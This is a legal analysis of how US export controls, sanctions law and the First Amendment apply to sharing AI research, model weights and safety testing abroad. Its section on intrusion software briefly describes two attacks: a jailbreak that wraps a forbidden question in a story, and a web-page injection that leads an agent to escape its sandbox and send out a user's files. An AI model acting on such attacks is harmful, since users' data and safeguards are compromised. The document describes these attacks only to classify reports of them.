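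Congress has written a free speech protection into the statutes on economic sanctions, which are a separate body of law from export controls. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the US embargoes on countries such as Iran and Cuba. The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using the main sanctions statutes to restrict trade in informational materials, such as books, films and recordings. In 1994 Congress extended it to every format and medium. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats the amendment as a parallel to the EAR's exemption for published software, since both write First Amendment values into the rules. The amendment is harder to remove than the exemption because it is a statute, which OFAC cannot repeal.

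The Berman Amendment leaves two gaps for researchers. It does not protect material that the government controls to prevent proliferation or terrorism, and it limits only the sanctions statutes, not the 2018 act that authorizes the EAR.

OFAC read the amendment as covering only works that were already finished. In 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of technical journals, that it could print papers by authors in Iran but needed a license to edit them, because reordering sentences or correcting grammar counted as a service to Iran. After protests, OFAC accepted in April 2004 that the IEEE's peer review and copy editing needed no license. Publishers' and writers' groups sued that September over the remaining limits, and in December OFAC issued a standing permission for ordinary publishing work that excluded the governments of sanctioned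 countries. The dispute ended without a court ruling on how far the amendment reaches. A journal can now edit an Iranian academic's paper on AI safety, but the permission doesn't cover an American who helps an Iranian government laboratory develop the research.

### Where courts are likely to draw the line

Speech is safest when it is general. The more closely a speaker tailors information to one recipient's project, the more the speech resembles Edler's help to the French company. A lecture on detecting deception in models is general discussion, while adapting a detector to a foreign company's unreleased model is tailored instruction. Many exchanges fall in between, such as a long answer to a foreign engineer's question after the lecture.

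Judges are also much more reluctant to stop publication than to regulate a private transfer. Warren knew of no earlier order like his own. Speech does not lose protection just because it is private, as the example of the engineer at home with friends shows, but an agreement or a joint project with the recipient weakens the speaker's position. AI safety work faces the same problem here as under the regulations, because a careful disclosure to one foreign institute is usually private, tailored and part of a joint project.

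The difference between an idea and a working tool also matters. A paper that describes an attack on a model's safeguards conveys ideas, even if a reader could build the attack from it. But a program that carries out the attack at the press of a key is closer to a tool, and after the Third Circuit's ruling, its author would have to show what the program communicates and to whom.

### Model weights

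Model weights are a hard case for the free speech argument because nobody can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at billions of numbers. On this view, weights don't gain protection just because people can learn about a model by studying it, since people can also learn about a padlock by taking it apart.

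Rozenshtein makes some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. Someone might also release weights as a protest against regulation, though even the protester could lose under intermediate scrutiny.

A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned in comments to the government that export controls on publishing model weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the old encryption controls.

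The Third Circuit's test gives this side a better argument than the slogan does. Some safety researchers study weights directly, using software to trace how a model reaches its answers, and they need the weights to check one another's findings. Releasing weights for that purpose is communication between experts, the use of code that *Corley* treated as speech. The argument would be strongest for a small research model. For a powerful commercial model, the government would reply that almost everyone who downloads it wants to run it, and that the restriction targets that use. Under current case law, the government would probably win, at least if it could show a serious danger.

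No court has ruled on the point. The best opportunity for a ruling so far came on June 12, 2026, when the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced AI models, and Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. EFF objected that the controls lacked clear and fair standards. Its objection is similar to the Justice Department's own objection of 1978, and a court could accept it without deciding whether a model is speech.

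Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling in August 2026, in a separate dispute with the Department of War. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) describes the ruling as concerning retaliation against a critic of the government. The ruling protects what the company says about policy but does not settle the legal status of its models.

### Model outputs

An AI model's text looks like speech, though no person wrote it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that courts should treat it as speech, because otherwise officials could decide which answers an AI system may give. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued similarly in a 2025 brief that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of a model's developers and users, and that users have a right to receive information. Opponents reply that a chatbot has no intentions, and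 that a company should be held responsible for a harmful product even if the product's output is words.

The brief concerned *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025, the Free Speech Center reported, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. The parties settled in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view. OpenAI now faces the same issue in Florida, where a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument.

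Foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, so the British institute could not claim a right to receive an American model's answers. The company would have to rely on its own right to speak, or on the rights of users in the United States. A researcher who quotes outputs in a paper is in a much stronger position, because the paper is the researcher's own speech.

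### Other countries

Outside the United States, the protection often comes from academic freedom, which courts weigh against security instead of starting from a presumption against licensing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and Germany's constitution protects research and teaching, but both allow limits. Section 8 of Britain's Export Control Act 2002 stops ministers from restricting the publication of information, or its communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than necessary. Article 47 of China's constitution promises freedom of research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for breaching it.

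### A conference talk and a debugging call

Suppose a researcher at the American company has developed a monitor that detects deceptive answers by reading a model's internal workings. With the company's permission, she presents it at an open conference to an audience that includes engineers from Beijing. The talk is exempt under the EAR as published information. If BIS removed that exemption and required a license, she would have a strong constitutional case, because she has no agreement with anyone in the audience, she is explaining ideas in public, and a license would be a prior restraint. The government would need to show an exceptional danger, and the possibility of a listener using the method in China would not be enough.

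A week later, a developer in Beijing calls because the monitor fails on his company's unreleased model. She studies his error logs, finds the fault, rewrites part of the code and sends it to him. Publication of the method does not exempt her new advice or code, because her help is private and tailored to his system, and the code is meant to run. She could argue, citing *Edler*, that she has no reason to expect a military use, and also that the monitor makes his model safer. If the regulations require a license for the monitor, neither argument is likely to defeat that requirement. Her legal position would be stronger if she published a general fix and sent him the link.

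## Whether a control list covers AI know-how, weights or safety methods

If no exemption covers a piece of information, whether it needs a license depends first on its classification, meaning which entry on the Commerce Control List, if any, describes it. As of December 2026, no entry describes most AI research. The list has detailed entries for the chips that train advanced models and for some hacking tools. It also had an entry for the weights of the most powerful models for 22 months, until BIS deleted it on November 19, 2026.

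### How to classify a piece of knowledge

Exporters normally classify their own items, and can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. They start with the product, because the list controls knowledge only by reference to the products it helps people make or run. An engineer who wants to send a document abroad asks which product it concerns and whether the list has an entry for that product. If it does, she finds the matching technology entry and checks what it covers, since some entries cover know-how for making a product but not for using it.

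She then applies the legal definition of technology, which, according to *Technology Definitions* from DTSA, the Pentagon's export control office, extends to information "necessary" for repair and refurbishing. Bare test scores may not meet this definition. Finally, she asks whether the information is "required" for the product to reach the performance that the list controls. If it is, the General Technology Note, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*, keeps it under control even when someone applies it to a lesser product. For example, a technique that takes a chip over the threshold stays controlled when an engineer uses it to improve a slower chip.

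An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry on the control list is classified as EAR99. Most EAR99 items can be exported to most places without a license. The exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to barred recipients or for forbidden uses.

Suppose an AI company has a confidential document that explains how to keep a large training run stable. The document helps produce a trained model, and no control-list entry describes such models, so the document is EAR99. SIPRI thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would usually remain uncontrolled even if the finished model were listed, because they have too many other applications to count as "required" for the model.

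The other document explains how to lay out the circuits of an AI chip. Entry 3A090 covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some denser chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end AI chips. That is about 15,800 per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Entry 3E001 covers the know-how required to develop or produce such chips, and sending it to China needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), sending it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand has also needed a license since November, unless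 the recipient's ultimate parent is American and the exporter files reports.

Companies that design chips and models together will have documents that are partly about chips and partly about models. Advice on changing the chip to suit the model may be required for making the chip, but advice on arranging the model's calculations to suit the chip is not.

Control lists have a separate test for software, which may apply to models because nobody has settled whether they are software or technology. Apart from programs that a list describes directly, it covers software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. A general chatbot might help a missile engineer, but it was not specially designed for missiles. SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose in the training data, especially data selected and labeled for one task, since raw data reveals little. Arms makers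 often prepare or commission their own data. By SIPRI's reasoning, a model trained on a company's own chip layouts to design better AI chips could fall under the chip entries, even though a general model does not. SIPRI adds that governments differ in how strictly they apply the test.

### The entry for model weights

The Biden administration tried to list weights directly in its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) published on January 15, 2025. The rule created ECCN 4E091, the first US list entry for AI models, which covered the "parameters", or weights, of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, operations meant the individual calculations of training, including later fine-tuning but not collecting and curating data. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in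 for the model's capability.

The entry had three main exclusions:

- It did not cover published weights.
- It did not cover a closed model built on an open one unless the extra training was substantial. Perkins Coie gives the limit as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.
- It did not cover closed models weaker than the best open one. In practice, each stronger open release raised the threshold for everybody, including a release by a Chinese company.

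Exporting listed weights to any country required a license. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a presumption of approval for organizations based in a few partner countries, including Britain, and a presumption of denial for all others. A foreign-product rule extended the control to weights that a company produced abroad on US-controlled chips. Permanent employees of any nationality could work with the weights without a license if their company was based in a partner country.

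Sharing the weights with the British institute would have been fairly easy under this rule, because a license exception let organizations from partner countries receive listed weights if they stored them securely. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the security conditions, which were demanding. The holder had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet staff, and limit how much data could leave through each connection. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, well-defined interface. The Beijing university would have faced a presumption of denial. Neither partner would have needed a license under 4E091 to learn how the company trained the model, because the entry listed only the weights. The security conditions did treat "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly confidential, so the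 drafters evidently saw that the method was sensitive too.

Companies were to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports. The announcement could not by itself repeal the rule. A formal repeal first went to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but BIS withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, confirmed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce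 the rule was a rule too, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

Anyone who read the regulations during those 18 months would therefore have found a worldwide license requirement for advanced weights that the government had publicly said it would not enforce. A cautious university lawyer and a confident company lawyer could have given opposite advice, each with some justification.

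The November 2026 chip rule ended the controls on model weights. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and recorded that it had never been enforced. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the provisions removed: ECCN 4E091, the license requirement for weights, the foreign-product rule for weights and the definition of "model weights". Some other parts of the 2025 rule survive, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign-product rule for chips. The November 2026 rule is an interim rule that is already in force, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

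Repeal also removed an indirect limit on cloud computing. Under the 2025 rule, a cloud provider that helped a Chinese company train a listed model risked aiding an unlicensed export of the weights. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned in May 2025 that dropping the entry would reopen a gap in the controls. BIS has now addressed that gap by controlling the chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies, returning to controls on hardware rather than weights.

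### Working out whether a model crossed the line

The threshold no longer applies, but the arithmetic is worth knowing, since a future rule could well use the same measure. Engineers estimate the computation for a standard language model with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about four more.

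Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. With 50 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over. A model of this size crosses the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens.

Suppose the company stops at 40 trillion tokens, then trains the model on another 2 trillion, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. This adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 1.008 × 10^26. Because the entry counted later training, the safety work would have helped put the weights on the control list.

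Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token should therefore be entered as 100 billion. The formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model generates much of its own training material, which takes additional computation. An estimate within a few percent of the threshold is too imprecise to establish whether a model is above or below it.

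Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the computation used in the largest training runs of January 2025, so the entry covered no existing model at first. Computation is easy to measure and hard to dispute, which is an advantage in a legal test, but it is a crude measure of danger. A small model trained on virus genetics could be far below the threshold and still worry a biologist. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it part of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

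### Intrusion software and the report of a flaw

The list entries that come closest to AI safety testing concern hacking. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", which is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

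The entries cover the systems and software for generating, delivering or commanding intrusion software (4A005 and 4D004 on the US list), and the technology for developing it (4E001.c). They do not cover intrusion software itself, because if they did, the victim of an attack could become an exporter by forwarding an infected file.

When BIS proposed its version in May 2015, security researchers objected strongly. A researcher who finds a flaw usually writes a small program to prove it is real, and that program tends to fit the definition of intrusion software. Explaining to a foreign manufacturer how the attack works could therefore count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Researchers also pointed out that licensing delays help attackers, who do not apply for licenses. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses because its security staff and the people they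 talk to are spread around the world. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo that year over the legal risk.

BIS dropped the proposal, and the US government went back to its Wassenaar partners. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organizations responsible for resolving it or coordinating that work. BIS put the revised entries into US law in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. A separate license exception permits many other exports of cybersecurity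 items, with tighter limits for China and some foreign governments.

Someone who reports a flaw in an AI model's safeguards probably doesn't need this carve-out in the ordinary case. Suppose a model will answer a forbidden question if the user puts it inside a certain kind of story. The story is text, not a program, and the computer still runs as its owner intended. The countermeasures in the definition are techniques for executing code safely, such as sandboxing (confining a program to a sealed-off part of the machine), which are quite different from a model's trained refusals. A report of the flaw is therefore EAR99.

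The answer changes when the model can take actions. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page might make an AI agent break out of its sandbox and send the user's private files to a stranger. If the attack relies on specially written code, that code looks much like intrusion software, and know-how for developing it may fall under 4E001.c. If the attack uses only plain English, a lawyer could still argue that no software is involved. Neither BIS nor a court has settled the question.

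For this kind of flaw, the exemption depends on the recipient's role. The company can explain the flaw to the agent's maker, in any country, if the maker will repair it. The British institute qualifies if it is coordinating the repair, and a written agreement giving it that role would help to prove it. The Beijing university probably qualifies if its own system has the same flaw and its staff are fixing it, but not if they only want to study the attack. The exemption covers only technology, so a program that generates working attacks automatically could still fall under 4D004, even if safety testers wrote it.

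The same entry may also cover some models. A general-purpose model that can write good attack code is hard to describe as "specially designed" for that purpose, but a version that a company has fine-tuned to write attacks for its own security tests fits that description much more easily. Testers who build such versions to find out how dangerous a model could become should classify them separately from the original.

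### Temporary listing

BIS can control an item before its Wassenaar partners agree to do so. It can place the item in a holding class called 0Y521 (the Y stands for the group letter, such as D for software) if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. A listing lasts a year, and BIS can renew it. BIS is meant to use that time to seek agreement with other countries.

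In January 2020 BIS used the class to control software specially designed to train neural networks to analyze satellite images and similar data. The entry, 0D521, covered only software with a graphical interface and several other listed features. Exports to every country except Canada needed a license. BIS renewed the listing in 2021 and 2022.

The entry was so narrow that it affected few researchers. But it shows that BIS can control a kind of AI training software quickly, without first asking for public comment, and that it can define an entry by one application instead of by model size. A company that relies on an EAR99 classification should therefore check it again before each transfer.

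### When one method improves both safety and capability

A harder problem is that much safety research also makes models more useful, so BIS would struggle to list dangerous AI knowledge and leave safety research alone even if it wanted to. In training from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use this training both to teach models to refuse harmful requests and to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for.

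No entry on the list separates a method's effect on safety from its effect on capability, and the legal tests are poorly suited to doing so. A hypothetical entry might cover models that can complete 80 percent of a set of difficult engineering tasks, along with the technology required to reach that level. A company's model completes 78 percent. Its safety team then invents a way of training the model to check its own work and admit mistakes, after which it deceives users less often and completes 83 percent. Because the method raised the model above the threshold, the method appears to be "required", and under the General Technology Note it would stay controlled even if a hospital wanted to use it on a much weaker model.

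The company would answer that the EAR define "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level, and that a method that improves any model, weak or strong, is not peculiar to the 80 percent mark. This is a good argument, and SIPRI's view of basic algorithms supports it, but it would also exempt nearly every important training method, including those developed purely to raise performance. The test therefore covers hardly any AI method unless it is read strictly enough to cover the safety method too.

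An exemption for research with a safety purpose would not solve this, because a sender can describe almost any research as safety research, sometimes accurately. The vulnerability carve-out is a more promising model because it depends on who receives the information and what they will do with it, rather than on whether the knowledge itself is good or bad. But a flaw report loses most of its value to an attacker once the recipient has fixed the flaw, whereas a better training method remains useful for years, and a recipient who adopts it for safety also keeps the extra performance. Drafters of an exemption for safety methods would have to accept that gain openly or limit the exemption to things like flaw reports and test results, where the side benefit to a competitor is smaller.

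For now the difficulty favors sharing. Because the control list has no entry for general-purpose models, a confidential method that makes them safer and one that only makes them stronger are both EAR99. To stop a particular transfer, the government has to use other powers, as it did in its June 2026 order directed at Anthropic.

### The partners' items on the US list

The classifications below assume ordinary commercial models, with nothing built for the military.

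| Item | Likely US classification, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper on deception | None needed, because it is outside the EAR | Private advice that goes beyond the paper needs its own classification |
| Unpublished test results | EAR99, if they count as technology at all | Details that would help someone make a listed item |
| Report of a safeguard flaw | EAR99 for a prompt that gets past refusals | Code that breaks into a computer may fall under 4E001.c, unless the report goes to those fixing the flaw |
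| Pathogen questions | Possibly an entry for know-how on listed pathogens | The content of each question and answer |
| Secret model weights | EAR99 since the repeal of 4E091 | Special design for a listed purpose, such as generating intrusion software |
| Training method | EAR99 | A new list entry, or a method required for a listed item such as an advanced chip |

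## Whether a conversation, a foreign colleague or remote access counts as an export

Most license requirements apply only when someone exports something, so the third step is to ask whether an export takes place. Under US law, an export can take place in a California meeting room, even if nothing crosses a border. But a researcher in London can use a model on a server in Oregon for a week without anyone exporting the model, at least under BIS's published interpretation of the law.

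### What counts as a transfer

The basic definition, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". This includes emailing a file or carrying it on a memory stick or on a laptop that the traveler never opens. If the file passes through other countries on the way, it counts as an export to its final destination.

For knowledge and software, the EAR add the term *release*. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or exchanges either with someone in speech or writing. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a page for staff of the US national laboratory at Stanford, also lists hands-on training in the use of controlled equipment.

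An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals controlled technology. A foreign visitor who walks past a rack of servers learns nothing about how to make the chips inside, so there is no release. If an engineer leaves a controlled chip design open on her screen and the visitor reads it, that is a release, whether or not she meant him to see it. By the same reasoning, a file on a shared drive has not been released to a foreign colleague who could open it but never has, though the company would need good access logs to prove he hadn't.

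The regulations call passwords and decryption keys "access information". Anyone who uses them to cause a release needs the same permission they would need to export the contents to the person who sees them. A company that sends a locked file to Beijing may therefore need permission to share the password.

### The foreign colleague

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. The rationale is that people take what they have learned home with them, but the rule applies even to someone who has no plans to leave.

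US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected individuals" are not foreign persons, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists all three as outside the rule. Protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum. Someone on a work or student visa is a foreign person, even after years of working for an American company.

The ITAR and the EAR define a foreign person the same way, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*, but they treat nationality differently. The EAR consider only the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the ITAR, a release is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The difference matters most for people who have emigrated more than once.

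| Employee in California | Destination under the EAR | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| British citizen on a work visa, formerly a Chinese citizen | Britain | Britain and China |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada, on a work visa | Canada | Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | None |

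The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in California run a controlled program, but may need a license to show him its source code. Model weights don't fit this distinction well. Giving controlled weights to a foreign colleague in the United States is an export if the weights are technology, but not if they are closer to object code. Sending them abroad is an export in either case. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights without settling whether models are technology, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

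### Two colleagues and one method

Suppose the American company's safety team in California includes Wen, a Chinese citizen, and Tom, a British citizen, both on work visas. The team leader wants to present an unpublished method for detecting deception in models. Under the control list of December 2026 the method is EAR99, so she can normally show it to both of them. (An order aimed at one company can change that. The one that Anthropic received in June 2026 at first covered its own foreign employees.)

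Suppose that BIS lists the method and requires a license for China but not for Britain. When the team leader puts up her first slide, she makes two exports. Showing it to Tom counts as an export to Britain and needs no license, but showing it to Wen counts as an export to China, so the company needs a license before she sees it. If Wen has since become a British citizen, the company needs no license for her either, because her earlier nationality doesn't count under the EAR. If she has a green card, showing her the slide isn't an export.

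Keeping Wen out of the meeting complies with the law only if nobody explains the method to her over lunch, because conversation also counts as an export. The company might instead show her the monitor's scores without explaining how it works, since scores alone may not count as technology. She could then use the results but not look for mistakes in the method, which would weaken the team's safety work. If she invented part of the method, nobody released that part to her, but sharing her colleagues' improvements to it with her could still require a license.

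The rule also applies abroad. If Tom moves to the British institute and explains the method to a Chinese colleague in London, the conversation can count as a *deemed reexport* to China under the EAR. BIS exempts some of these releases, so the institute would have to check the conditions before assuming it needs a license.

Nationality is a crude measure of risk, since a British employee may be careless or in debt and a Chinese one may have no remaining ties to China. But employers can easily check it from a passport, while a rule based on loyalty would require them to investigate their staff's private lives. The burden of a nationality rule depends mostly on how much the control list covers. As long as few AI methods are on the list, a team of mixed nationalities can usually work normally.

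### Encrypted files

Internet traffic takes unpredictable routes, and a cloud company may keep copies of a file in several countries. If each copy were an export, ordinary office work with controlled files would be almost impossible. The EAR deal with this by exempting encrypted files under four conditions, set out in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*:

- The technology or software is unclassified.
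- The sender secures it with end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US government standard called FIPS 140-2 (or a successor), with suitable handling of the keys, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country in group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

Data that merely passes through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

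Data counts as "end-to-end" encrypted here only if it stays encrypted from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within one country, to the intended recipient or the recipient's own boundary. No third party may have the means to decrypt it. Many ordinary cloud services fail this test because the provider holds the keys.

The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so the exemption can cover travelers. An engineer who flies to London with a properly encrypted laptop that only she can unlock does not export the controlled files on it by carrying them there. If she flies to Beijing and keeps the laptop in her hotel for a week, she is arguably storing the files in China intentionally, and she would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

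The exemption covers sending an encrypted file, but not giving the recipient the means to decrypt it. If the company sends encrypted files to the British institute and then gives it the key, the institute's staff can read the contents, so the company needs whatever permission it would have needed to send them in an ordinary email.

The ITAR have a similar exemption, in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, but with tighter limits. The intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone already authorized to have the data. The sender may not intentionally send the file to anyone in a country that the ITAR proscribe, store it there or send it from there. Under the EAR, a company could store an encrypted file with a foreign partner who has no key, but the ITAR would allow this only if the partner was already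 authorized to receive the contents.

### Using software without receiving it

Remote access means using a model or chip over a network while it stays on its owner's servers. Most companies offer their models this way, through a website or an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive its answers.

BIS addressed cloud computing in advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which give the agency's reading of its own rules but are not regulations. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also concluded that letting a foreigner remotely use software on a US server was not an export, provided that the user could not download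 the software and received no code, software license key or controlled technology.

That last condition matters because the opinions concern access to the program, and the output returned over the network can be a separate export. If a model's answer contains controlled know-how, such as how to make a listed item, the company has sent that know-how abroad even though the model stayed where it was.

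All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on them. The June order to Anthropic departed from them by treating access to two models as a release.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) argues that the bill is needed because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not explicitly address remote access.

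The House version of the US *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US export jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but the bill does not change the standard for criminal guilt.

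If the bill passed, the department would still have to issue rules before anyone needed a license. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the rules but would not need their approval. The rules could cover far more than chips because the bill also applies to software and technology. A foreign institute that tests a model by API could then need permission even though it never receives the weights.

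The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee. The committee already had a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after the referral.

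As of early December, the Remote Access Security Act is not law, but it may still pass as part of the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Banking Committee agreed on December 3 to attach three export control bills to the defense bill. According to *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026), Senator Jim Banks said that legislation from McCormick, the companion bill's lead sponsor, was "baked into that bill as well", but he did not name the legislation.

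Mayer Brown reasons from the bill's existence that if Congress thinks BIS needs new authority to regulate remote access, BIS probably lacks that authority now. The inference supports the three opinions but is not conclusive. Legislators sometimes put an agency's existing power into statute to protect it from lawsuits, and judges are wary of reading much into a bill that has not passed.

### The November 2026 rule on data centers

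The rule that BIS put into force on November 19, 2026 concerns chips and computing power. Although its title includes "remote access", it is not a rule about using AI models. It covers software and technology only where they are associated with the listed chips and computers, and it does not restrict sharing safety research.

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent them in another country, which is the problem the rule addresses. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the bureau aims to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The text of the rule, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), names training advanced models as the use it is meant to hinder.

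According to Morrison Foerster, a new section, 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and related items anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data center using them will provide a significant amount of computing power and that the customers will be companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or roughly 760 high-end chips.

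Data centers that share workloads as one system count together. The requirement also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, and when a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own product. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

Under the rule, whether shipping or transferring the chip requires a license depends on whom the data center will serve. The rule does not make the Chinese customer's use of the chip an export. In Wiley's view, the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

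The Beijing university's safety experiment, on a few dozen rented chips, is far below the threshold. But the threshold appears to apply to the total a data center provides to all such customers, so an operator close to the limit may turn away a small customer. The university can still discuss its experiment with the American company, subject to the other rules.

### Testing by API or holding the weights

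If the British institute wants to test the company's unreleased model for dangerous abilities, the company can send the institute the weights or let it use the model through an API.

Sending the weights to Britain is an export. As long as weights are classified as EAR99, the export will usually need no license. The weights remain subject to the EAR in London, though, and the institute would have to check the rules again before passing them to a partner in a third country. With the weights on its own machines, the institute can run any test it likes. It can remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them, trace how the model reaches an answer, and repeat the work a year later on exactly the same version. But someone could then steal the weights from the institute as well.

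If the institute uses the API instead, its staff in London send questions to a model running on the company's servers in the United States. Under the three advisory opinions, the company does not export the model. API access is a form of *structured access*, in which a developer lets outsiders use a model through an interface it controls. The company can record every request, limit what the testers do and cut them off if something goes wrong.

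The legal advantage of API access is greatest when the weights would need a license. If the government had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the Beijing university could still have tested the most powerful closed models by API without a license for the weights, as long as the opinions held and no other restriction applied.

But the interface protects only what is never sent through it. The model's answers go to London, and in a test of weapons knowledge the most important answers are the ones most likely to contain controlled technology. Sending the institute's questions the other way may be an export under British law. If a company engineer helps the testers by explaining on a call how the model was built, that explanation is a release like any other, wherever the model is located.

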